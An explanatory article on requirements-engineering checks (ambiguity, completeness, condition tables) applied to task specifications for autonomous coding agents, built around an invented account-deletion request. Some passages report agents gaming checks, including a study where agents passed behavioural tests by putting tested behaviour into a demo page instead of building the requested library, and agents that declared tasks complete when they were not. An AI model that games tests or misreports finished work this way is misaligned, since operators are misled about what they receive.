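# Requirements Checks on Task Specifications for Autonomous Coding Agents

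## What gap opens between a request and what a coding agent does?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests in a loop, and decides when the task is done. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. The task specification is everything the operator states before work starts, including the request, constraints, examples and tests. Operators rarely state everything they want. When they leave something open, the agent makes a choice and builds on it, and the operator may not find out until the program runs.

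Software engineers had this problem long before language models. Requirements engineering, the study of how to state what a system must do, grew into its own research community in the 1990s. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde describes its work as eliciting, evaluating, specifying, consolidating and changing the requirements for a software system. The field offers checks for unclear and missing requirements and a precise account of how a requirement relates to a program.

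### How an agent works and when it stops

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop. The harness combines the operator's message with standing instructions and a description of the working environment, and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message, which can report finished work or contain a question. In both cases, control goes back to the operator.

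Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Given the request "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the suite again. This request is finished when the suite passes, but many requests have no such clear endpoint.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops working on an ordinary prompt when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Operators can replace that judgement by using the /goal command to state a condition. Each time Claude tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends Claude back to work until the condition is met or Claude reaches a turn limit.

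Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes keep working after the task is done. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch (the agent's changes to the code) after every step of runs on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real software issues, then scored each distinct patch with tests the agents never saw. In their main settings, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch, and agents spent most of those steps on further checking. In 1 to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the run ended unsolved. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one of their two harnesses, 80 to 87% of those runs ended with the model submitting the patch it already had when the tests passed.

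Stopping too early causes the operator more trouble. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real sessions. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a feature worked. The agent declared all ten tasks complete, but the developer's next message reported a runtime error from a missing database column.

One cause is missing information. *Finding the Right Fit*, a 2026 comparison of models and harnesses, notes that no harness in the study showed the agent the acceptance criterion, the stated condition that the finished work must meet, so each agent had to construct its own. The paper also examines 45 failed tasks from one pairing of model and harness, and places the bottleneck in verifying completion at the end of the run. In three of those tasks, the agent noticed a discrepancy during its own checks, blamed it on something outside the work, and stopped.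 The grader then failed exactly that item. An agent's report of success therefore means that the work meets a criterion the agent derived from the task specification, and any fault in the specification can carry over into that criterion.

### Requirements, specifications and the world

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues, among them the meaning of requirements refinement. Their framework separates three sorts of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* condenses:

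- A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true in the environment, the part of the real world that matters to the project.
- Domain knowledge, W, describes what is true of that environment with or without the program.
- A specification, S, describes what the program must do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly.

The three belong together in one formula:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. Jackson (1997) writes E for W in *The meaning of requirements* and stresses that the relation is an entailment, not just an implication. An implication would itself be one more assertion about the world, whereas an entailment requires no knowledge of the environment beyond W.

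Jackson's running example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the program can only switch a motor and read sensors. Domain knowledge connects the motor and sensors to the car's position: a floor's sensor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car in fact coasted for 20 inches, the same program would still meet its specification, but passengers would face a step of nearly a foot.

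Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give a case where W is missing. If traffic lights never show green in both directions, it follows that cars never collide only once we add the assumptions that drivers obey the lights and that cars work. They also give a case where W is false. An aircraft's software permitted reverse thrust only when its sensors detected turning wheels, on the assumption that wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. On a wet runway the plane slid without its wheels turning, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. Van Lamsweerde thinks this assumption might explain a serious incident with an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair a failed argument: strengthening the specification, strengthening the domain knowledge, or weakening the requirement. Strengthening the domain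 knowledge helps only if the added assumption is true.

A task specification for a coding agent is looser than S. It usually mixes wishes about the world with instructions about the program and leaves out most of W, which the agent then has to supply.

### One request and three programs

Take an invented request: "Delete the accounts of inactive users every night." Behind it stands a requirement, perhaps that abandoned accounts disappear and nobody who still uses the service loses an account. An agent might settle on this S: each night, delete every account whose last recorded login is more than 90 days old. The argument from S to R needs a W, namely that every use of the service updates the login record. One line is enough to break it:

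If customers who connect through another program never update the login record, S holds, W is false, and active customers lose their accounts.

The agent could also have chosen differently. All three programs below do what the words ask.

| Program | Which accounts it selects | What it does to them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No login for 90 days | Erases the account and all its records |
| 2 | No login for a year | Blocks the account and marks it as deleted, so that staff can restore it |
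| 3 | The status field reads "inactive", which this database sets after a failed payment | Erases the account and keeps the invoices |

A customer who takes four months of leave loses everything under program 1 and nothing under program 2, while the outcome under program 3 depends on a credit card.

### Underspecification as a difference between two sets

Let P be the set of programs that a task specification permits, and A the set that the operator would accept. The specification is underspecified if P contains at least one program outside A. Suppose the operator of the invented service would accept only program 2. Then programs 1 and 3 are in P but outside A, so an agent can follow the request exactly and still deliver a program the operator rejects.

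Research on formal specifications uses the same comparison. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats an informal text as representing the set of behaviours the user intends, and calls a formula sound if it admits only behaviours in that set. No tool can check this automatically, because only the user knows the intended set. *SpecRL* (2026) instead compares a specification with the behaviours of an existing program, and calls it complete if it admits no others. Its example of an incomplete specification is one for a maximum function that allows any sufficiently large number as the result.

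P can hold many programs without any fault in the request. *Position* (2026), a paper on why natural language should not fully replace formal languages, distinguishes omissions where the speaker has unstated preferences from those where the speaker is indifferent, as in "use any reasonable color scheme". Only unstated preferences can lead to a misunderstanding. The speaker probably doesn't care whether the deletion job starts at one o'clock or at two. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a query as underspecified unless it and its context determine a unique sequence of actions. Nearly every request for software would fail that standard, including many that cause no trouble.

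But an agent that reads the project can rule out programs that the request alone would allow. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a small sample of 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have come from the project itself. In the paper's example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments went through, so retrying those payments would charge customers twice.

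A task specification can be underspecified because it is ambiguous, incomplete, or both. It is ambiguous if a statement has more than one reasonable reading and the readings permit different sets of programs. "Inactive" might mean "has not logged in lately" or "has the status inactive", and "delete" might mean erasing a record or hiding it. A specification is incomplete if information is still missing after the readings are settled. Even if the operator confirms that "inactive" refers to logins and "delete" to erasure, the request gives no number of days and no rule for an account with an unpaid invoice, so P still contains programs the operator would reject. Excluding them requires adding information to the request, not just choosing among readings.

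Omissions are also harder to spot, since no word in the text points to them. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) deals with both faults in the documents that define communication protocols. There, a formal syntax defines every valid message, so a reader can look for a message whose handling the prose does not settle. An operator's request comes with no such inventory of cases. (Ambiguity itself has several types, which call for different checks.)

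### Three gaps between the wish and the program

*Intent Formalization* (2026) uses "intent gap" to mean the whole distance between what a user means and what a program does, and argues that AI widens it, partly because users now accept code with little or no review. Dividing this gap into three parts makes it easier to decide which remedy helps where.

The intention-to-text gap lies between what the operator wants and what the task specification states. Underspecification belongs here.

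The text-to-check gap lies between the task specification and the tests used to judge the work, which may come from the operator or the agent. Suppose the check for the deletion job creates one user who last logged in two years ago and another who logged in yesterday, runs the job, and passes if only the second user can still log in. Programs 1 and 2 both pass, although one destroys data and the other preserves it. A program that somebody has to start by hand also passes, because the check omits the request's explicit requirement that the job run nightly.

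The check-to-delivery gap is the difference between passing a check and doing the work the check is meant to verify. An agent could write a program that deletes only the account with the first test user's name. The program would pass the check, but no real inactive user would ever lose an account. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure should capture. A loose check makes reward hacking possible, but an agent given one can still do the whole job.

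An experiment at Microsoft produced both outcomes under the same tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. In 12 runs, the agents could execute 222 behavioural tests without seeing their source. In seven of those runs, the agent put tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the matching parts of the library unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222. Four other runs passed all 222 tests with a library that implemented the behaviour itself. Ma and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where the measure itself is leaky, so they do not apply it here, where a correct library would pass every test. The seven runs do count under the broader definition above, because the score was meant to show that the agent had built a reusable library,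 and the agent achieved it without delivering one.

### Where a check before the work can act

A pre-execution filter checks the task specification before the agent acts, and either lets it through, returns questions or sends it back. For the deletion request, it might return questions about whether "inactive" refers to logins or to the status field, how many days must pass, and what should happen to accounts with unpaid invoices. Each answer removes programs from P that the operator would reject. The filter can find points where the permitted programs differ in ways that might matter and return questions about them, but it cannot compute the difference between P and A, since only the operator can say what belongs in A. If it reads the request without the project, it will also return questions whose answers are already in the project.

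All of this narrows the intention-to-text gap. The text-to-check gap narrows only if the filter also produces acceptance criteria, such as "after the job has run, every account with an unpaid invoice still exists", and someone turns them into the tests used to judge the work. The check-to-delivery gap opens only after the filter has finished and the agent has started work.

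## How do ambiguity checks work?

Developers often fail to notice that a requirement is ambiguous. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, call the cause unconscious disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind for the only one. A coding agent that reads "inactive" as "no login for 90 days" and starts work may be doing the same. Ambiguity checks reveal the other readings before anyone builds on the wrong one, by searching the text for risky words, comparing what several people understood, or limiting the sentences an author may write.

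### The kinds of ambiguity

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has several meanings. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) find in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that related meanings cause more trouble than unrelated ones, because readers need more context to tell them apart than to tell a river bank from a savings bank. In one of their examples, a user presses two buttons and "the alarm is turned off". This could mean that the alarm stops ringing for now or that the device can no longer ring at all. The word "delete" in the deletion request is ambiguous in the same way.

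A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its grammar allows more than one reading. In "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours", the last five words can modify "weather", which would require a forecast, or "show", which would require a display that stays on for a day. The deletion request has the same problem. "Every night" can modify "delete" or "inactive", and if it modifies "inactive", the job would target people who use the service only by day.

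Coordination ambiguity, another syntactic type, arises when a sentence mixes "and" with "or", or puts one adjective before two nouns. Berry and colleagues discuss a rule that aircraft shall raise an alert if they are non-friendly and have an unknown mission or might soon enter restricted airspace. A friendly aircraft heading for restricted airspace raises an alert if "and" binds first, but not if "or" does. One remedy in the handbook is to add a test case in which the expected output for a friendly aircraft is no alarm. A request to delete "inactive users and guests" is ambiguous in the same way, because it may or may not include active guests.

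Scope ambiguity arises when words such as "all", "a" and "not" can apply to more or less of a sentence. "All sections have a hallway" may describe one shared hallway or one for each section. An operator who asks for "a log of all deletions" probably wants a single log, but the grammar also allows one per deletion.

Referential ambiguity occurs when a pronoun or similar expression can refer to more than one thing, as in "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze." The consequences could be worse if an operator tells a coding agent, "Send inactive users their invoices before you delete them," because "them" could mean the users or the invoices.

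A vague word has borderline cases. For example, a man 1.8 meters tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further investigation will settle the matter. A requirement is vague when nobody can tell how to measure success, as with "fast response time". "Inactive" is vague as well as ambiguous, because a customer who has been away for two months is a borderline case. Only a number can settle it, so vagueness overlaps with incompleteness. Berry and colleagues distinguish vagueness from generality. The word "cousin" is general because it covers men and women, and a speaker can use it without having either in mind. "Every night" is general about the hour in much the same way.

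A reader who knows only the language will miss many ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues cite a requirement to shut off pumps if the water level in a tank remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds. Because the level varies, the rule might refer to its mean, median, root mean square or minimum over those seconds. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the other readings. With large, rapid waves, the level keeps dipping below 100 meters, so the water can become dangerously high without triggering the shut-off. For one requirements document, Kamsties and colleagues report 4 purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project. The double meaning of "inactive" is of the second kind, because a reader has to know that the database has a status field with that value.

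### Searching for risky words

The simplest checks compare the text with a list of words and phrases. Wilson's *Writing Effective Requirements Specifications* describes ARM, a tool that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran on more than 50 requirements documents. ARM treats a line as a requirement if it contains a command word such as "shall" or "must", and takes the words just before that word as the requirement's subject. It also counts words that leave the developer a choice, and weak phrases such as "adequate" and "as appropriate". It counts two weak phrases in Wilson's sample requirement, which says a system shall have "the capability to" generate maintenance reports that include, "at a minimum", three schedules. The deletion request contains no weak phrases, and ARM would not treat it as a requirement because it has no command word.

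QuARS adds an analysis of sentence structure. *QuARS* (Lami, 2005) lists the tool's indicators, which include vague words, expressions of opinion, optional parts, weak verbs, and subjects or objects named only generically. The tool also flags sentences with more than one main verb or subject, and words for a class of things that lack a modifier to say which one. In the deletion request, "users" has the modifier "inactive", but that word is itself the problem, and QuARS would catch it only if someone had added it to one of the tool's dictionaries.

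*Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) borrows the idea of a "smell" from programming, where it means a visible symptom of bad code. A requirement smell has a specific location in the text and a specific detection method. It points to a possible defect, which a person still has to judge. The paper's prototype, Smella, splits a document into single requirements and labels each word with its part of speech, inflection and dictionary form. It then looks for listed words and grammatical patterns, and marks the matches as a spell checker would.

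Pairs of researchers inspected 616 findings from three companies and a university course to measure precision, the share of flagged passages that really have the smell.

| Smell | Example | How Smella finds it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "simple and efficient" | Word list | 96% |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "too low" | Word list | 81% |
| Loopholes | "as far as possible" | Word list | 72% |
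| Non-verifiable terms | "sufficient measurement accuracy" | Word list | 70% |
| Superlatives | "the highest resolution" | Form of the word | 49% |
| Comparatives | "more exact" | Form of the word | 48% |
| Negative statements | "must not sign off users" | Part of speech and word list | 33% |
| Vague pronouns | "which", with two possible nouns before it | Part of speech | 26% |

Recall, the share of existing smells that Smella finds, averaged 82% in a sample of about 16,000 words. This figure overstates Smella's performance because Femmer and colleagues excluded phrases it missed only because a word wasn't on its list, on the grounds that users can extend the list. Smella could therefore miss a word like "inactive" every time without lowering its measured recall.

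Smella would probably flag nothing in the deletion request, which has no pronoun, comparison, negation or stock vague word. A clearer version is "If a user has not logged in for more than 90 days, erase the account." Here the tool would probably flag "not" as a negative statement and "more" as a comparative. Both would be false alarms of a type that Femmer and colleagues often found, because the rules don't check whether a word is part of a condition.

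### What a false alarm costs

Smella's precision averaged 59% across the eight smells. This average gives rare smells the same weight as common ones, and vague pronouns, the least precise category, made up more than half of everything Smella flagged. Weighting each smell by its frequency lowers precision to about 38%. At that rate, only about 16 of the roughly 44 findings per 1,000 words would be correct. The documents were in German, where gender and case often leave only one noun that a pronoun could refer to, so results might differ for English text. A detector tuned to one industry's requirements can do considerably better.

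In the experience of Femmer and colleagues, checking a finding often takes just a few seconds. At that rate, a reviewer would need perhaps twenty minutes to check 220 findings in a 5,000-word document. They consider this tolerable but still advise users to concentrate on the more precise smells. A pre-execution filter must be more precise if it turns each finding into a question, because the operator has to read the question, think and reply while the work is paused. After a run of pointless questions, the operator may stop reading them carefully.

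Other researchers worry more about missed faults. If a tool catches most cases of a fault, reviewers may stop looking for it and miss the rest. SREE, a detector developed by Tjong and Berry, therefore aims for 100% recall on the ambiguities it covers. It uses large word lists instead of language processing, which makes mistakes of its own. Its reported precision is 66 to 68%. Tjong (2008) counts any requirement that contains "all", "any", "or", "only", "it" or a plural noun as potentially ambiguous. By that standard, "accounts" and "users" are both suspect. The rule is crude, but here it raises the useful question of whether to remove an account shared by three colleagues when one is inactive.

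### Harmful and harmless ambiguity

A detector can correctly flag a smell that isn't worth fixing. At TechDivision, a German web developer, Femmer and colleagues showed two practitioners 20 findings that the researchers had confirmed as genuine smells. The practitioners considered 65% of them relevant and would have acted on half. They dismissed four because the smell was in the part of a user story that explains the reason for a feature, and nobody at the company implements or tests that part. One pronoun had puzzled the researchers but was clear to both practitioners, who knew the system.

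Chantree and colleagues (2006) called an ambiguity harmful ("nocuous") if readers interpret the sentence differently, and harmless if they all interpret it the same way. The same ambiguity can therefore be harmful in one team and harmless in another. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) applied the distinction to pronouns and similar references. In the deletion request, the ambiguity about what "every night" modifies is harmless, because nobody will take it to mean users who are inactive every night. "Inactive" and "delete" are harmful if the accountant and the database administrator interpret them differently.

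A tool's score can depend heavily on the standard used to judge it. In the comparison by Femmer and colleagues, a detector built by Gleich and colleagues had a precision of 34% when judged against what people marked as ambiguous, and 97% when judged against a standard based mostly on writing guidelines. Harmful ambiguities are also hard to predict from the text. Chantree and colleagues' detector for coordination ambiguity had a recall of between 2% and 58%.

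Much ambiguity turns out to be harmless. In experiments by Kamsties and colleagues, students translating requirements into a formal model detected only 9% of the ambiguities but interpreted 72% of them correctly anyway.

Agreement among readers doesn't prove that a requirement is unambiguous. Berry and colleagues admit that they saw no ambiguity in the pump requirement and, like the engineers, assumed the minimum because the text didn't mention waves. Chantree and colleagues' definition would class the requirement as harmless if every reader made that assumption. For a coding agent's task, the operator and the agent need to agree, so agreement between the operator and ten developers proves little if the agent reads the task differently.

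### Comparing independent readings

Alan Davis, a requirements researcher, suggested giving a sentence to ten people and asking each for an interpretation. If their interpretations differ, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Berry and colleagues point out that an eleventh reader might still find a new meaning, but they count comparing interpretations among the most effective methods for finding ambiguity. Kamsties and colleagues call it the most effective of all, though practical only for small sets of requirements. Requests to coding agents are often small enough for this method.

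The readers must answer separately, or the first answer will influence the rest. A concrete case works better than a paraphrase, because rewording "delete inactive accounts every night" as "remove unused accounts each night" only swaps one set of unclear words for another. Suppose we ask what the database should contain tomorrow morning for a customer who last logged in four months ago. The administrator might answer "nothing", while someone in customer support expects a blocked account that staff can restore. The accountant, who thinks of "inactive" as a payment status, might expect no change at all. Comparing these answers shows that the readers interpret "inactive" and "delete" differently, but it reveals no disagreement about "every night". It will also miss customers who connect through another program and never update the login record, unless one of the readers happens to know about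 them.

A guided inspection needs fewer people. Reviewers work through a checklist of ambiguity types, checking, for example, whether a phrase can refer to more than one object. Kamsties and colleagues see little use in the single question "is the requirement ambiguous?", because people who have settled on one reading will answer no. Their own method still missed most of the ambiguities. Teams of three student reviewers, who spent 4.5 hours in total, detected 18% with a general technique and 25% with one tailored to the type of system.

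Inspections can also find ambiguities that appear only when requirements are read together, which a word list applied to one requirement at a time will miss. Kamsties and colleagues have reviewers write down how each requirement affects the others. They try this on a nuclear safety system where an operator can block a safety signal by pressing a button. Another requirement permits a "manual block" only while the pressure is below a threshold. If "manual block" means pressing the button, the block can stay in force after the pressure rises again, but if it means the resulting state, the block has to end. Adding "Users can reactivate their accounts within 30 days" to the deletion request would create a similar problem, because the 30 days could run from the last login or from the deletion.

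In the simplest comparison of interpretations, one reader explains the requirement back to its author, who corrects any misinterpretation. An agent that sets out its plan before editing files lets the operator correct misinterpretations in the same way, if the plan states the choices that matter, such as erasing accounts rather than blocking them.

### Restricting the sentences

A formal notation gives each statement one meaning, but somebody has to translate the original wording into it. Kamsties and colleagues warn that this translation often turns an ambiguous requirement into an unambiguously wrong one. An agent that turns a request straight into code runs the same risk.

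Templates for ordinary sentences are a compromise. The best-known set comes from the engine maker Rolls-Royce. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, aims to reduce the imprecision of unrestricted language. The templates below follow the wording in the short guide *EARS-Requirements*, and the examples for the deletion service are invented.

| Use | Template | Example |
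|---|---|---|
| Always applies | `The <system> shall <requirement>` | The account service shall keep every unpaid invoice. |
| Event | `WHEN <trigger> the <system> shall <requirement>` | When a user asks for a copy of their data, the account service shall send it. |
| Unwanted behavior | `IF <condition>, THEN the <system> shall <requirement>` | If a deletion run stops halfway, then the account service shall alert the administrator. |
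| State | `WHILE <state> the <system> shall <requirement>` | While a payment is pending, the account service shall keep the account. |
| Optional feature | `WHERE <feature is included> the <system> shall <requirement>` | Where the service offers shared accounts, the account service shall check the last login of every member. |

Requirements writers can combine the templates, for instance by putting a state before an event. Glinz's *Requirements Engineering I* illustrates the template for unwanted behavior with an aircraft control system that switches to modeled airspeed when a flag marks the computed airspeed as faulty.

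Written as an event-driven requirement, the deletion request becomes "When the clock reaches 02:00 UTC, the account service shall delete the accounts of inactive users." The template requires the author to name the component that acts and when it acts. A specific time replaces "every night", so the request can no longer be misread as referring to users who are inactive at night. But "inactive" and "delete" are unchanged, because EARS prescribes sentence structure and leaves word choice to the author. The IF template may remind an author to consider failures, but a document can conform to EARS without any IF requirements.

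### What a check of wording cannot see

A requirement can pass ambiguity checks and still be wrong. Suppose the operator clarifies every ambiguous word and writes: "If a user has not logged in for 90 days, then the account service shall erase the account at 02:00 UTC." This sentence passes the word lists once a reviewer dismisses the false alarm over "not", it fits a template, and independent readers will probably agree on what it means. But it also erases the accounts of customers who are on leave or who use the service through another program. The reverse-thrust rule from the runway accident would also pass, although it was wrong for a wet runway: "While the wheels are turning, when the pilot commands reverse thrust, the control system shall permit it."

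The toolmakers acknowledge limits on what these checks can detect. Wilson emphasizes that ARM does not try to assess whether requirements are correct. Lami leaves consistency and completeness out of the quality model behind QuARS because words and grammar alone reveal too little about them. Femmer and colleagues consider it impossible to detect wrong or missing domain information unless someone first formalizes the domain's concepts. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models could still produce faulty code from requirements without smells.

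Ambiguity checks can't detect a missing requirement because they examine only what is written. For example, ten readers can agree on what the eight-word deletion request means without any of them considering unpaid invoices.

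## How do completeness checks and acceptance criteria work?

A completeness check compares a specification with something outside it, such as a standard list of topics, a model of the situations the program can meet, or the operator's goals. A reader needs this kind of comparison to notice that the deletion request leaves out unpaid invoices. Each check can find a gap only if the list, model, or goals it uses cover the missing item.

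### Complete relative to what?

Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, hold that requirements must contain enough information to distinguish the desired program from every undesired one. In the terms used earlier, P must contain no program outside A. No analysis of the requirements document alone can establish this. For example, an autopilot may or may not control the throttle, and only somebody who knows what the system is for can say whether a throttle requirement is missing. Jaffe and Leveson call this external completeness.

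A reader can check whether the document is internally complete, meaning it contains the answers to the questions its own content raises. If the requirements describe an alert for an aircraft flying too low, they should also describe what the air traffic controller sees once the aircraft returns to a safe altitude. If a request describes a job that blocks accounts, it should also describe how a blocked account becomes active again.

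Whether a specification counts as complete also depends on who is reading it. A developer may find a document incomplete because it doesn't cover recording data for diagnosis, while the customer sees no gap. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) notes that engineers can define completeness only relative to something else, such as the results of an earlier hazard analysis.

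*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) calls it a fallacy to describe requirements as complete when they keep changing along with the software. It recommends a partial but sufficient document that the stakeholders accept as the source of answers about the product. Jaffe and Leveson also allow gaps that don't matter for the application, such as what hour the deletion job starts.

### Templates and safety checklists

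The best-known template for requirements documents is IEEE 830, a recommended practice last revised in 1998. By its criteria, a good document is correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, ranked by importance or stability, verifiable, modifiable and traceable. A complete document must contain all significant requirements on functions, performance, design constraints, attributes such as security, and external interfaces. It must define a response to every realizable class of input, including invalid input, in every realizable class of situation. It must also label its figures and tables and define its terms and units. A document with an entry marked "to be determined" is incomplete, and its author must explain why the answer is missing, who will supply it and by when.

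ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, which replaced IEEE 830 in 2011, lists separate qualities for a single requirement and for a whole set. In the 2018 edition, a single requirement should be necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular (covering only one thing), feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming (following the agreed template). A set should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible and possible to validate. A requirement can therefore be complete by itself while the set has gaps. For example, "The account service shall keep every unpaid invoice for ten years" needs no further explanation, but the set has a gap if no other requirement covers the account to which the invoice belongs.

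The headings of IEEE 830 can help the operator ask useful questions about the deletion request. Under "assumptions and dependencies", the operator would have to consider whether every use of the service updates the login record. "External interfaces" might remind them of the billing system and the unpaid invoices. But an author can write something under a heading without deciding anything, as in "Security: the service shall be secure", and a check that only looks for text under each heading will accept this.

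Safety checklists cover specific situations, which makes them harder to satisfy with an empty sentence. Jaffe and Leveson derive their criteria from the ways a program's environment can violate its designers' assumptions, and support many of the criteria with reports of accidents and faults. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later turned criteria like these into a list of questions for reviewers of spacecraft software. The table pairs some of Jaffe and Leveson's cases with questions about the invented service.

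| Situation | What went wrong elsewhere | Question for the deletion service |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up after a pause | A computer stopped while counting the revolutions of a pump that fed a chemical reactor. It later resumed the old count and overcharged the reactor. | If the job has been off for a month, does it delete the whole backlog on its first night back? |
| Unexpected value | American air traffic software did not allow for zero longitude, and in Britain it folded the map in two at Greenwich. | What happens to an account whose last login is blank or lies in the future? |
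| Missing response | A broken thermometer kept reading zero, so a controller kept a steel furnace at full power until it burned out. | How long does the job wait for the billing system, and what does it do then? |
| Overload | When a bank's central computer could not keep up, its cash machines paid out without regard to the balance. | If the job can't check every account before morning, does it skip the rest or delete them unchecked? |
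| Old data | Somebody pressed the "close" switch for a bomber's weapons bay door while a mechanical lock held it open. Hours later, maintenance staff removed the lock and the door closed. | If the job lists accounts at midnight and deletes them at two, what happens to a user who logs in at one? |

Jaffe and Leveson also examine requirements that depend on something not happening. "If there is no input for 10 seconds, then produce an output" is incomplete because it doesn't specify when the 10 seconds begin. "No login for 90 days" has the same problem. An account opened yesterday and not yet used has had no login in the past 90 days, so a program that follows the rule literally could delete it. The requirement needs a starting event, such as the last login or, if there is none, the creation of the account.

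Working through every such question produces a specification that Jaffe and Leveson call large, tedious and unwieldy. They suggest using a hazard analysis to decide which parts deserve the effort. For the deletion service, questions about permanently erasing data would come before questions about the log format.

### Covering every case exactly once

A program can search requirements for gaps if they are written as rules with conditions. One method that allows this is Software Cost Reduction (SCR), which engineers have used for aircraft and nuclear power plants. An SCR condition table lists the values an output can take and the condition under which it takes each one. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) defines two properties that the conditions c₁ to cₙ in each row must have. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means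 "not".

Coverage: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ = true

Disjointness: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ = false, for every pair with i ≠ j

Coverage means that at least one condition holds in every possible case. Disjointness means that no two conditions hold in the same case. When a set of conditions has both properties, each case has exactly one outcome.

Suppose the operator of the deletion service has expanded the request into two sentences. "Keep the account if its user has logged in within the last 90 days or if it is under a legal hold", which is an instruction to preserve records for a court case or an investigation. "Erase the account if its user has not logged in for more than 90 days and has no unpaid balance." Both sound sensible. Let L stand for "more than 90 days since the last login", U for "unpaid balance" and H for "legal hold". The conditions are then:

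Keep: ¬L ∨ H

Erase: L ∧ ¬U

For Coverage, we join the conditions with "or", which gives ¬L ∨ H ∨ (L ∧ ¬U) and simplifies to ¬L ∨ H ∨ ¬U. This is false when L and U are true and H is false, so no rule covers a long-absent user who owes money and is not under a legal hold. For Disjointness, we join the conditions with "and", which gives L ∧ H ∧ ¬U. This is true for a long-absent user who owes nothing but is under a legal hold, so both outcomes apply to that user.

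| Time since last login | Unpaid balance | Legal hold | Outcome under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | Yes or no | Yes or no | Keep |
| More than 90 days | No | No | Erase |
| More than 90 days | No | Yes | **Conflict: keep and erase** |
| More than 90 days | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| More than 90 days | Yes | No | **Not covered** |

The operator might decide that a legal hold always takes priority and that the service should block a debtor's account instead of erasing it. "Erase" then applies under L ∧ ¬U ∧ ¬H, a new outcome "block" applies under L ∧ U ∧ ¬H, "keep" is unchanged, and the rules pass both tests. The tests show where the two faults are but don't determine how to resolve them, and the opposite decisions could also have passed.

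A table that passes also has an advantage over a list of "if" sentences, because it gives each case exactly one outcome and so excludes the others. The sentence "If a user has been away for 90 days, erase the account" doesn't forbid the program from erasing other accounts as well. Jaffe and Leveson therefore take a requirement to mean that the output must occur when its trigger does and must not occur otherwise.

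Heitmeyer and colleagues tested their checker on the requirements for the flight software of the A-7, a US Navy attack aircraft. Two teams, one of them the engineers who maintained the software, had already reviewed the document. In 36 condition tables, the checker reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, and all 17 were missing cases. Reviewers can find an overlap by comparing entries in the same table, but they can find a missing case only if they know every value a variable can take. The document often gave those values elsewhere or not at all. Nine of the 17 errors came from one variable with a third value that the tables omitted.

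The checker also found 57 overlaps in much larger tables that describe how the software changes from one mode to another, though a few probably involved events that can't occur. Many of the overlaps came from older prose documents. The whole analysis took 245 seconds. Heimdahl and Leveson's tool for a related notation applied the same two tests to large parts of the requirements for TCAS II, a collision avoidance system for airliners. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that this tool also found errors an extensive manual review had missed.

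These results compare well with those of the word-based detectors, whose findings were often false alarms. But someone must first choose the variables and write the requirements as tables. The deletion table has no column for customers who connect through another program, so neither test can reveal that the rules omit them. The table also treats L as either true or false. If the login field can be blank, L has a third value, much like the troublesome variable in the A-7 document.

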